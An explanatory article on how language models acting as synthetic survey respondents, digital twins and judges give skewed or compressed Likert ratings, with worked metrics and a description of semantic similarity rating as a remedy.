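# Skewed and compressed Likert ratings from language models, and whether free-text answers correct them

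## Likert ratings and how their distortions are measured

A Likert rating is an answer on a short ordered scale, usually of five or seven points, with labels that run from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The American social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the format in 1932 to measure attitudes, and it is still the most common way for survey researchers to turn an opinion into a number. Strictly, a single question is a Likert item and the scale is the sum or average of several items, but in practice people say "Likert scale" for both.

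Since 2023, researchers and companies have increasingly used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to fill in these scales as well. Compared with human ratings, the models' ratings are often too favourable or pile up on one or two scale points. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, argued that asking for a number causes much of this distortion. The team, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, had models answer in a sentence or two and then converted the text into a rating. Other researchers attribute the distortion to the model itself, or to the practice of taking a single answer when the model could supply a probability for each possible answer. These explanations predict different errors, so it matters which error a given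 set of ratings contains.

### Three uses of model ratings

Most of the evidence comes from models that stand in for survey participants. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, call the simulated person a "synthetic respondent". The model usually receives a persona, which describes the person it should answer as. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey. Their sample persona is a 47-year-old Polish woman in a small town, in paid work and "coping on present income", with 21 further lines on her values, such as how far following rules is "like me". The model must then report how worried she is about climate change by returning one of five listed options and nothing else. An answer like this, given without first writing out any reasoning,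 is a direct rating. Each persona copies one real person, so that person's own answer is the benchmark.

Models also score material produced by others, such as summaries, chatbot replies and clinical drawings, and their scores are compared with those of human graders. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several earlier studies found that models used this way cluster their scores toward the centre of the scale and avoid the extremes.

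In the third use, the model answers for itself on a personality inventory or a questionnaire about risk. Nobody knows the right answers, so researchers have to look for inconsistencies between the model's answers.

### From tokens to ratings

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. A reply of "4" is therefore a single draw, and "3" and "5" may also have had sizeable probabilities. Researchers can read these probabilities directly or estimate them by repeating the question and counting the replies. They can also ask the model to state in words how likely each option is, but its answer is also generated text and may not match the results of the other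 two methods.

One way to turn a written answer into a rating is to use an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, so software can compare the vector for "I'd probably buy it" with the vectors for sentences that represent each point on the scale.

### Shifted averages, missing variance and regression to the mean

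Three different things go by loose names such as "skew" and "regression to the mean" in this literature.

The first is a shifted average. Suchecki and Florès express it in human standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of spread):

shift = (synthetic mean − human mean) / human SD

Across 15 attitude questions, the average size of the shift was 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. The direction varied by question, with both models' synthetic respondents more interested in politics than the people they copied (+0.79 and +0.64) but less religious (−0.25 and −0.17). Positivity bias is a shift toward the favourable end of the scale, so the term applies only to questions that have one.

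Compression means that ratings vary less than the benchmark ratings do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports it as the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one. For the median model, this ratio was .55 on one workplace questionnaire and .47 on another. Some researchers report the ratio of variances instead, which can make the same data look much more compressed. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a ratio of .55 becomes about .30.

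A model can skew its ratings without compressing them much, or the reverse. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 673 people's ratings of short videos on seven-point items with those of two models given the same videos and the participants' profiles. Gemini 3 Flash rated too low, with a mean of 2.66 against the human 3.51. Qwen 3 Omni's main fault was clustering near the midpoint, with an SD of 0.82 against the human 1.43. Despite its low mean, Gemini followed the order of the human ratings more closely, with a correlation of .38 against Qwen's .24.

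Ratings that bunch on a few points can still have high variance. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the most popular option accounted for about 46% of each model's answers and 30% of the human ones. Yet on six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers had a larger variance than people's because the few points it used most were far apart.

Regression to the mean is a statistical property of prediction. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes it as universal wherever two paired measures correlate imperfectly. If one member of a pair is extreme, the best guess for the other is less extreme. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* uses height as an example. Suppose parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with SDs of 2 and 2.8 and a correlation of .5. The slope of the prediction line is .5 × 2.8 / 2 = .7. For a parent of 70.2 inches, one SD above average, the predicted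 child is 69.6 inches tall, only half an SD above average. Although this prediction contains no mistake, a list of such predictions will always vary less than the heights of actual children.

Predictions made with little information gather at the average of the thing predicted, which may be far from the middle of the scale. If people average 4.0 on a five-point item, a forecaster who knows that average but little about each person will mostly answer "4". A model that mostly answers "3" is instead compressing its answers around a point that is too low. Maier and colleagues list "regression-to-the-mean" among the artefacts of direct elicitation, but their models' answers gathered at "3" while the human average in their personal-care surveys was 4.0.

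### Favourable compared with what?

Ratings are over-positive only relative to a benchmark, usually human ratings, which have biases of their own. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. Another is satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort. Consumer panels also show a positivity bias, rating products more favourably than their later behaviour would justify. Hou and Wang add that a survey's sample may miss part of the population and that some of the people it reaches decline to answer.

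A synthetic panel that rates a product lower than a human panel does is too negative as a copy of the survey. It might predict sales better or worse than the human panel, and the survey alone is not enough to determine which.

Models may not have picked up human biases from human text. Braun asked five models yes/no questions about legal texts. In English, turning a neutral choice between two options into a yes/no question raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. For four of the five models, the extra "no" answers persisted when the question became "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

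When models report their own attitudes, item wording can help separate bias from content. Personality inventories mix forward items ("I worry about things") with reversed ones ("I keep my cool"). An anxious respondent gives high ratings to the first kind and low ratings to the second, whereas someone who favours high numbers rates both highly. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses the average rating for each kind to calculate trait and bias separately. The trait, measured from the scale's midpoint, is half the difference when the reversed average is subtracted from the forward one. The bias is half the sum of the two averages, minus the midpoint. On a five-point scale, forward and reversed averages of 4 and 2 mean a trait one point above the midpoint and no bias, while averages of 4 and 4 mean a trait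 at the midpoint and a bias of one point. Across 56 models, this directional bias made up 81–90% of the variation between models on five personality traits, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so the bias is not a general tendency to agree.

### KS similarity

To compare whole distributions, Maier and colleagues use a score based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let F(r) be the share of human answers at or below scale point r, and G(r) the same share for the synthetic panel. Then

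KS similarity = 1 − max |F(r) − G(r)|, with the maximum taken over r = 1, …, 5.

A value of 1 means the distributions are identical. Suppose, for example, that 3% of people answer "1", 5% answer "2", 17% answer "3", 39% answer "4" and 36% answer "5".

| Panel | Shares for points 1 to 5 | Cumulative shares | Mean | SD | KS similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .03, .05, .17, .39, .36 | .03, .08, .25, .64, 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | – |
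| Everyone answers "3" | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 0 | .25 |
| Everyone answers "4" | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 0 | .64 |
| Too favourable | 0, 0, .05, .35, .60 | 0, 0, .05, .40, 1 | 4.55 | .59 | .76 |

For the panel that only answers "3", the largest gap is at point 3, where the cumulative share is .25 for humans and 1 for the panel. The gap of .75 gives a similarity of .25. The favourable panel differs most from humans at point 4 (.40 against .64) and scores .76, although its mean is more than half a human SD too high and its spread is little more than half the human one. A panel with the right mean and no variance still scores .64. The score combines shift and compression in one number, so readers also need the mean and SD.

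Maier and colleagues concede that KS similarity is technically unsuited to ordinal data, where the distance between "3" and "4" has no fixed size. They keep it because it is easy to interpret and takes the order of the points into account, so a misplaced peak lowers the score more the further it is from the correct position. Means and SDs depend more on equal spacing than KS similarity does, so the objection gives little reason to prefer them.

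### Correlation attainment

A company testing product ideas may care less about the shape of the answers than about which product comes out ahead. The natural measure is the correlation between the synthetic and the human averages across products. But when products score close together, chance differences between samples blur the human ranking too, and even a second human panel would not reproduce it. Maier and colleagues therefore split the human participants in each survey into two random halves and correlate the product averages of one half with those of the other. They also correlate the first half with a synthetic sample of equal size, repeat the procedure 2,000 times and divide the average results:

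correlation attainment = E[R(human, synthetic)] / E[R(human, human)]

Suppose the true product averages have an SD of .1, and each half contains 100 people whose answers have an SD of 1.0. The sampling error in each average is then also .1, as large as the real differences, and the two halves correlate at about .50. A synthetic panel with a correlation of .40 would reach 80% of the correlation between the halves.

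A synthetic panel can exceed the human–human correlation, which Maier and colleagues treat as a theoretical maximum. That correlation is better read as the result of a second human panel of the same size. In the example, synthetic averages that exactly matched the true ones would correlate with the human half at √.50, or .71, for an attainment of 141%. A panel whose answers vary little within each product has less noisy averages, so the compression that lowers its KS similarity can raise its attainment, as long as the differences between products remain.

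The two scores are independent in principle. A panel that draws every answer from the human shares in the table, whatever the product, ranks products at random, but its KS similarity is close to 1 if people's answers to each product roughly follow those shares. Conversely, if three products have human averages of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2, a panel could answer "4" 2%, 4% and 6% of the time and "3" otherwise. Its averages of 3.02, 3.04 and 3.06 would correlate perfectly with the human ones, but its KS similarity for the middle product would be .29 if human answers follow the table. Real panels come near both cases. GPT-4o's direct ratings in Maier and colleagues' study had a KS similarity of .26 and an attainment of about 80%, while written answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted without a persona, had a KS similarity of .91 and an attainment of only 50%.

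### Variance between and within respondents

Compression can arise in two places, and the law of total variance separates them. Think of each respondent as having a distribution of possible answers, with its own average, the expected answer. The total variance of a panel is the variance between respondents' expected answers plus the average variance within each respondent's distribution. If Y is the answer and X identifies the respondent,

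Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The human distribution in the table has a variance of 1.0. If half the respondents have an expected answer of 3.5 and the other half 4.5, the variance between them is 0.25, so the other 0.75 is variance around those expected answers. A model that reported each respondent's expected answer exactly, without rounding, would be right on average about everyone, but its answers would have half the human SD.

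A survey normally records one answer per person, so the second term cannot be observed. Hou and Wang therefore let X stand for the respondent's profile, which means "within" also covers the differences between people who share a profile. Under that definition, Suchecki and Florès found that their 31 persona attributes predicted .192 of the variance in human answers and left .808 unexplained. As fractions of the same human variance, the between-persona and within-persona parts were .617 and .255 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and .468 and .147 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's total of .872 is close to the human total of 1 because its answers vary far too much between personas and far too little among people who share one, and these two large errors partly offset each other.

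The human figure also gives a rough estimate of how much compression honest prediction would cause. If a forecaster knew only those attributes and made the best linear prediction for each person, the SD of the predictions would be √.192, or .44, times the human value. This is the same shrinkage as in the height example, with a correlation of .44 instead of .5. The ratios of .55 and .47 in *Plausible but Not Valid* are fairly close to .44, but they come from other questionnaires, and a similar amount of compression could have a different cause.

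## What directly requested ratings look like

### An early warning

In 2023, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could replace the participants in an American election survey (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024). They wrote a persona for each of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study, giving the participant's age, income, party, ideology and other characteristics. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answered about 30 times as each persona, rating groups including Democrats, Muslims and women on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The prompt asked for the rating before the explanation, so these were direct ratings.

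The model's average ratings were close to the human ones, but its individual ratings varied less. Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions predicting the ratings from people's characteristics, using the human data and then the synthetic data. The coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. Small changes in prompt wording shifted the results, and the same prompt produced a different distribution in July 2023 than in April because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

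Newer models still have these problems. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with another large American survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. They found that the models differed greatly from one another, performed weakly on subgroups and were severely sensitive to wording. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, switched to GPT-5, had it reason in writing before answering, and told it whether each person had voted and one of that person's attitudes. None of these changes reliably improved accuracy against a survey of 1,500 American adults. Verasight, which published that report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but the report's findings agree with the academic work.

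However, low variance is no longer universal. As the previous section described, Gemini 2.5 Flash's total variance came close to the human total in Suchecki and Florès's data, but it was distributed differently from the human variance.

### Compression around different points

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent whose persona comes from one real person's answers to many earlier questions. The Twin-2K-500 dataset has more than 500 such answers from each of 2,058 American adults. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 answer the ten five-point items of the Health Care System Distrust Scale as 500 of these people. They compared the results with those of 400 Philadelphia jurors from a study published in 2004.

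Across items, the SD of the twins' answers ranged from .30 to .99, while the jurors' ranged from 1.02 to 1.40. The median ratio of the twins' SD to the jurors' was .55.

On nine of the ten items, the twins' average was further from the midpoint than the jurors' average. This does not fit well with Wu and colleagues' description of the twins' answers as clustering around the centre and avoiding the extremes. The clearest case is "I receive high-quality medical care from the health care system", which the researchers reverse-scored so that a high number means distrust. The jurors averaged 2.64 and the twins 1.42, so at least 58% of the twins must have chosen the most trusting answer. The twins' answers were too similar to one another, but the answer they clustered around changed from item to item and was sometimes extreme.

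The twins were more trusting than the jurors, but they were also more inclined to agree with any statement. Before reverse-scoring, they agreed much more than the jurors with the three statements that praise the health care system (an average of 4.21 against 3.15) and almost as much with the seven critical ones (3.23 against 3.32). The formulas from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff's work on personality inventories divide the gap between twins and jurors into a shift of about half a point toward trust and another half point toward agreeing with any statement. This division is rough because the praising and critical statements are not matched opposites.

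The benchmark is a weak basis for judging the averages, because trust in American health care may have changed over two decades and Philadelphia jurors are not a national sample. These two facts seem less likely to explain why the spread of answers is half as large.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared digital twins built on newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, with the people they copied. The twins' answers again varied too little in decision-making tasks, and on single items the correlation between twin and person was mostly below .30. In every task, the twin's answer minus the person's fell as the person's answer rose, so the twins overstated low answers relative to high ones.

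This resembles a pull toward the middle, but almost any imperfect copy produces it. If r is the correlation between twins and people, the slope of the error is

slope = r × (SD of twins / SD of people) − 1.

Twins with the same SD as humans and a correlation of .30 would have a slope of −.70 even without compression. The negative slopes therefore mainly show that the twins are inaccurate.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, also found reduced variance, and an average correlation of .20 between twins and people. At that correlation, the best linear prediction of each person's answer would have a fifth of the human SD. A panel with the same correlation and half the human SD would vary too little to resemble a sample of people, but still more than good predictions of individuals should.

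Ratings do shift toward the middle in clinical scoring. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The paper compared their scores with human scores. GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5. Gemini and Claude compressed the scale even more.

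At the ends of a scale, errors can only go toward the centre, so even an unbiased rater would show some of this pattern. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human scores. GPT-5 erred toward the centre on 34.0% of all drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. The difference of about eight percentage points is a better measure of GPT-5's bias than the raw 34.0%.

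Reluctance to use the endpoints may not explain all of that excess. GPT-5 gave a "5" to 26 of the 100 drawings that humans had scored 4, and to only 22 of those they had scored 5. The researchers argue that the model can award a "5" and so must be holding back. But the similar rates also mean that GPT-5 could not distinguish a 4 from a 5 as the human raters did. Their argument is stronger at the low end. GPT-5 gave a "0" to about a third of the drawings that humans had scored 0 and to only two of those they had scored 1, so it could distinguish the two but used too strict a threshold for a "0".

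### Generous judges

Judge models, which grade text written by other models, more often err upward. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5 using a written description of each score. Human scores were available for 4,781 of the answers. GPT-4o and Mistral Small both favoured a score of 4, and Mistral Small gave it more often than the human graders did. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5. The prompt told the judges to write detailed feedback before the score, so these were not direct ratings, and writing an assessment first evidently does not guarantee that the scores spread out.

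*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) measured generosity more directly. Native speakers graded 302 model answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Five models also graded the answers, but none graded answers from its own provider. The graders used a checklist that added points for correct content and subtracted points for errors, and each grade was a percentage of the maximum score. The table shows how far each judge was from the human grades, first as a signed difference and then as an absolute difference.

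| Judge | Average error (percentage points) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

Four of the five judges were lenient on average. Grok had the smallest lenient bias but the largest errors, because it often rated one answer far too low and another far too high.

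The design makes leniency easier to find than strictness. The human graders read each answer and then wrote penalty items only for the errors they found. A judge that disagrees about a penalty can therefore only be more lenient than the human, so it can be stricter only on items that award points. GPT-5.4 was still slightly strict. The human baseline is also uncertain, because only one person graded each answer and the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones.

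### A lean toward "no"

Braun found that, in English, the models he tested leaned toward "no" even when "no" meant agreement. If they had instead learned to agree with whatever a question asserts, they would rate any favourably worded item favourably. He tested nearly 38,000 question variations, whereas an earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues used 176 questions on acquiescence and found no consistent pattern.

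The lean depends on the language and the model. In German, turning the neutral choice into a yes/no question raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 132% for Llama 3.1 8B and 220% for Mistral Small. The number fell by 24% for GPT-4o, although it had leaned toward "no" in English. In Polish, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer "no"-side answers and the other four models gave more.

The models in Braun's study gave one-word answers about legal texts without taking on a persona. The health care twins, which answered as particular people on a five-point scale, seemed to lean toward agreement. We can't assume that either result holds for the other kind of task.

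### Bias that changes with the topic

On attitude surveys, the direction of error can change with the subject of the question, so subtracting the same constant from every rating cannot correct it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a finding, apparently from Boelaert and colleagues' work on "machine bias", that models' answers to the World Values Survey vary little and have a bias that changes with the topic. Suchecki and Florès's synthetic respondents likewise overstated interest in politics and understated religiosity.

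The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared synthetic respondents with high-quality opinion polls of the kind it runs. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reported that the synthetic respondents tended to err by making some answers look nearly universal and by exaggerating differences between demographic groups. A companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reported that the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

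In some of Zhang and Ma's experiments, the twins were nearly unanimous. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in one scenario, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, across the five models with reported figures. In a task that involved betting repeatedly on uncertain outcomes, every model chose the option that maximises the chance of being right, while only 30% of people did. The twins' answers were close to what a textbook would recommend, which on such questions can be at the end of the scale.

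### Group differences that shrink or grow

A synthetic panel can also put groups in the right order and get the distances between them wrong. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) uses a ratio to measure this:

ratio = SD of synthetic group averages / SD of human group averages

The panel compresses the differences between groups when the ratio is below 1 and exaggerates them when it is above 1. Suppose three age groups average 2, 3 and 4 in a human survey and 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 in a synthetic one. The averages correlate perfectly, but the synthetic differences are a fifth the size of the human ones, so the ratio is .2. In the study, synthetic and human averages for age and education groups generally correlated above .98 on two outcomes, but the differences between groups were not always the right size. A random forest, a conventional statistical learning method, reproduced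 the levels more accurately.

Whether models reproduce differences between groups depends partly on what the question is about. *Necessary for What?* (2026) divides a set of Pew questions into those about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should be responsible for. The median model reproduced 76% of the 474 group differences in circumstances but only 22% of the 807 differences in attitudes. Models also reversed differences in attitudes more often. The gap remained among large differences alone, so the difficulty of reproducing small ones does not fully explain it.

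One plausible reason is that a person's circumstances follow more directly from the facts in a persona than their views do. For example, someone's income predicts their savings much better than it predicts their views on inequality.

These flattened differences and the exaggerated ones that Smith reported may both be real, even though both studies used Pew questions, because a panel can exaggerate some group differences and flatten others. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* also found flattening in a commercial система called THESEUS, which pulled every party group toward an even split. Its estimates were off by 13.8 percentage points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall result, so an accurate total does not mean that the estimates for each group are accurate.

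Hou and Wang reviewed 19 reports on group differences and concluded that accuracy varies with the demographic characteristic, the country and the cultural dimension.

### Conditions that go with each error

The direction of error varies across tasks. Models rated text too generously, rated clock drawings too harshly or too generously depending on the drawing, and were biased in different directions on different survey topics. Most studies changed several conditions at once, so we can only partly separate which conditions predict the error.

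Ratings can differ between models even when everything else is the same. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o favoured different scores for the same set of answers, and on the Arabic checklist GPT-5.4 was slightly strict while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient. In Shrestha and colleagues' video study, Gemini rated too low and Qwen stayed near the midpoint. But the general-purpose models all compressed their ratings of the clock drawings in the same way, so the task seems to matter more than the model there.

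We can't tell from these results how the number of scale points affects ratings, because the questions differed along with the scales. Avoidance of both endpoints was clearest on the six-point clinical scale, and in Maier and colleagues' study, direct ratings of personal-care products clustered at the midpoint of a five-point scale. But the health care twins also answered on a five-point scale, and many of their answers were near its ends.

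Familiar topics tend to produce smaller errors. THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model may have seen many published results. Accuracy on such a question is weak evidence that the model can simulate people's opinions on a new one.

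Richer personas help on some questions. Hou and Wang cite an experiment with the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, in which adding survey and interview answers to the personas raised accuracy on unseen items from 60.4% to 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. The added answers closed about two-thirds of the gap to that ceiling.

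The relevance of the details in a persona seems to matter more than the amount of detail. When Zhang and Ma's twins took a personality test, a subset of personality-related details worked almost as well as the full persona, while demographics alone did worse. Most of ChatGPT's accuracy on Bisbee and colleagues' thermometers came from the persona's political characteristics. The GPT-5 test by Morris and colleagues is a partial exception because the added attitude did not reliably help.

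Several researchers also changed the prompt and measured what happened to the errors.

| Change | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 example drawings with their scores | *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* | GPT-5's average error fell from .67 to .56 points; correct "5"s rose from 22% to 52%, correct "0"s from 35% to 41% |
| Clinical terms removed | *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* | Average error rose from .67 to .82; correct "5"s fell to 5% |
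| Letters or Roman numerals instead of digits | Li and colleagues | GPT-4o changed 16–23% of its scores; the overall distribution stayed similar |
| An example answer worth 5 points | Li and colleagues | GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores; agreement with human graders improved |
| "Don't you agree …?" instead of a plain yes/no question | Braun | In English, the increase in "no" answers shrank from 31–203% to 21–148% |
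| Dates and news from the pandemic | Zhang and Ma | Accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less for three of four models |

The largest improvements came from examples that showed the model what a score meant in the task. Changing the symbols for the scores did much less, which suggests that the digits themselves do not cause judges to favour a "4" or a "5". Asking for any fixed category could still have that effect, because a letter grade is also a choice from five options.

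Examples can also introduce errors. When Li and colleagues supplied an example answer scored 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give other answers a similar score. Only the 5-point example improved accuracy without pulling scores strongly toward 5.

The clock study removed the clinical terms to test whether medical language made the models overcautious. The errors grew, so medical language is unlikely to be the cause, and it was probably helping the models interpret the drawings. Even with the 30 examples, the ratings were still quite compressed. GPT-5 scored nearly half of the best drawings too low and about 59% of the worst ones too high.

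## The view that asking for a number causes the distortion

Most of the ratings described so far came from models that had to choose one option on a fixed scale. Maier and colleagues argue that this requirement causes much of the distortion. In their view, a model can react to a product much as consumers do, but most of that reaction is lost when the model has to answer with a digit.

Maier and colleagues base their case partly on the text that models learn to predict. They think their method works for oral care because the training data probably includes many forum posts and reviews on the subject. People who write about toothpaste complain about the price, or say they might try it if it really whitened their teeth. They seldom state their intention to buy with just a digit, so a direct rating requires a kind of answer that is rare in the training data. Reviews often include stars, but reviewers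 usually use them to rate a product they have already bought.

Models may also have habits in choosing digits. Thomas Wiecki, a co-author who leads PyMC Labs, told a class of software engineers that a model forced to pick a number will avoid conflict and "say something middle of the road". The write-up of his talk, hugobowne's *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, compares this with how models pick 7 far too often when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. If models choose "3" out of a similar habit, the rating carries little information about the product.

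A written opinion also rarely matches one scale point. Maier and colleagues give the example of someone who would probably buy a product, likes how convenient it is and thinks the price is acceptable. One reader could reasonably call that a 4 and another a 5. Choosing either number discards the ambiguity, and a model asked for a direct rating has to choose before it has written anything.

Researchers can test this view without training a model or showing it any survey data, by keeping the model, the persona and the product the same and changing only how the answer becomes a rating. If asking for a number causes the distortion, this change should make the ratings look much more like people's. If the model instead represents consumers inaccurately, its written answers should contain the same error.

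### Direct and follow-up ratings

Maier and colleagues compared three procedures that all begin with a persona, a product description and the question "How likely are you to purchase the product?"

For a direct rating, the model replies with a single token, one of the digits from 1 to 5.

For a follow-up rating, the researchers first ask the model for a brief answer in words. They then give the same model the role of a "Likert rating expert" and have it convert that answer into a digit. They lower the temperature to 0.3 for the conversion to make it more repeatable.

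Because a follow-up rating is still a digit that a language model produces on request, it tests the narrower claim that the distortion comes from asking for the number before the model has written anything. These ratings may also still vary too little. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), ratings that models gave to written answers had about a quarter of the variance of ratings based on semantic similarity.

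### Semantic similarity rating

Semantic similarity rating (SSR) starts from the same written answer but never asks the model for a digit. It compares the answer with five anchor statements, which the researchers wrote in advance to represent the five scale points. The anchor for 1 describes a purchase as unlikely, the one for 3 expresses indifference or uncertainty, and the one for 5 expresses at least a possible intention to buy.

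hugobowne gives "It's unlikely that I'd buy it" as an anchor for 1 and "It's somewhat possible I'd buy it" as one for 4. The researchers kept the anchors short and general enough to fit any consumer product, and they worded them to suit the way models write. A lukewarm phrase can therefore stand for a 4, although a survey participant might want to be surer than that before choosing one.

An embedding model turns the answer and each anchor into a vector. Maier and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and a larger version gave almost the same results. SSR then calculates the cosine similarity between the answer's vector, v(t), and the vector of the anchor for scale point r, v(r):

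s(r) = v(r) · v(t) / (|v(r)| × |v(t)|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or .96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

These similarities are too alike to serve as probabilities. A sentence that calls a purchase very likely and one that calls it very unlikely have opposite meanings, but both are short statements about buying something, so their vectors lie close together. Any answer about buying will be fairly similar to all five anchors. SSR removes this shared part by subtracting the lowest of the five similarities, s(min), from each of them. It then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

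p(r) = (s(r) − s(min)) / Σ (s(k) − s(min)), with the sum taken over k = 1, …, 5.

Suppose a favourable answer has similarities of .40, .44, .48, .55 and .60 with the anchors for 1 to 5. Subtracting .40 from each leaves 0, .04, .08, .15 and .20. Dividing these by their sum, .47, gives the probabilities in the third row of the table below. Their mean is 4.09, which suits a favourable answer. If SSR skipped the subtraction and only divided the similarities by their sum, 2.47, the distribution would be almost flat and the mean would be 3.21.

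| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | .40 | .44 | .48 | .55 | .60 | – |
| Probability without subtraction | .162 | .178 | .194 | .223 | .243 | 3.21 |
| Probability with subtraction (ε = 0, T = 1) | 0 | .085 | .170 | .319 | .426 | 4.09 |
| ε = .04 | .078 | .078 | .157 | .294 | .392 | 3.84 |
| T = 0.5 | 0 | .023 | .091 | .319 | .567 | 4.43 |
| T = 2 | 0 | .152 | .215 | .294 | .339 | 3.82 |

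The last three rows show two optional adjustments. Subtraction always gives the least similar anchor a probability of zero, however close it was to the others. The parameter ε softens this by adding a small amount to that anchor alone before the division. The parameter T works like a temperature, but is separate from the temperature at which the language model writes its answer. SSR raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a T below 1 concentrates the distribution on the best-matching anchors and a T above 1 spreads it out. Maier and colleagues left ε at 0 and T at 1 in their main runs. A first test of other values suggested that 1 was a reasonable but not optimal choice for T.

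The formula uses only the relative sizes of the gaps between similarities. Similarities of .400, .404, .408, .415 and .420 would produce the same probabilities as the worked case, even though such an answer hardly favours any anchor over another. An answer about a different subject would also produce an ordinary-looking distribution, because SSR has no built-in way to flag text that doesn't fit the scale.

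Maier and colleagues wrote six sets of anchors, ran the calculation with each and averaged the six distributions, so that the result would depend less on the wording of any one set. Averaging also removes most of the zero probabilities. Suppose the same answer has similarities of .38, .36, .45, .52 and .54 to the anchors in a second set. The anchor for 2 is now the worst match, and the probabilities are .044, 0, .200, .356 and .400. The average of the two sets is .022, .043, .185, .337 and .413. A scale point keeps a probability of zero only if its anchor is the worst match in every set.

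Finally, SSR averages the synthetic respondents' distributions to get the panel's distribution. Each respondent contributes a spread of ratings instead of one rating, so the panel's ratings vary even if every respondent writes the same answer. If they all wrote the answer in the worked case, the panel would still have a KS similarity of .93 with the human distribution used as an example in the first section.

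### Results from 57 product surveys

The test data came from 57 consumer surveys with 9,300 participants. Each survey tested a different idea for a personal-care product on its own group of 150 to 400 Americans. Participants saw a slide describing the product, often with a picture, and rated how likely they were to buy it. The researchers knew the age, gender and location of most participants and the income of some, but only nine surveys recorded ethnicity.

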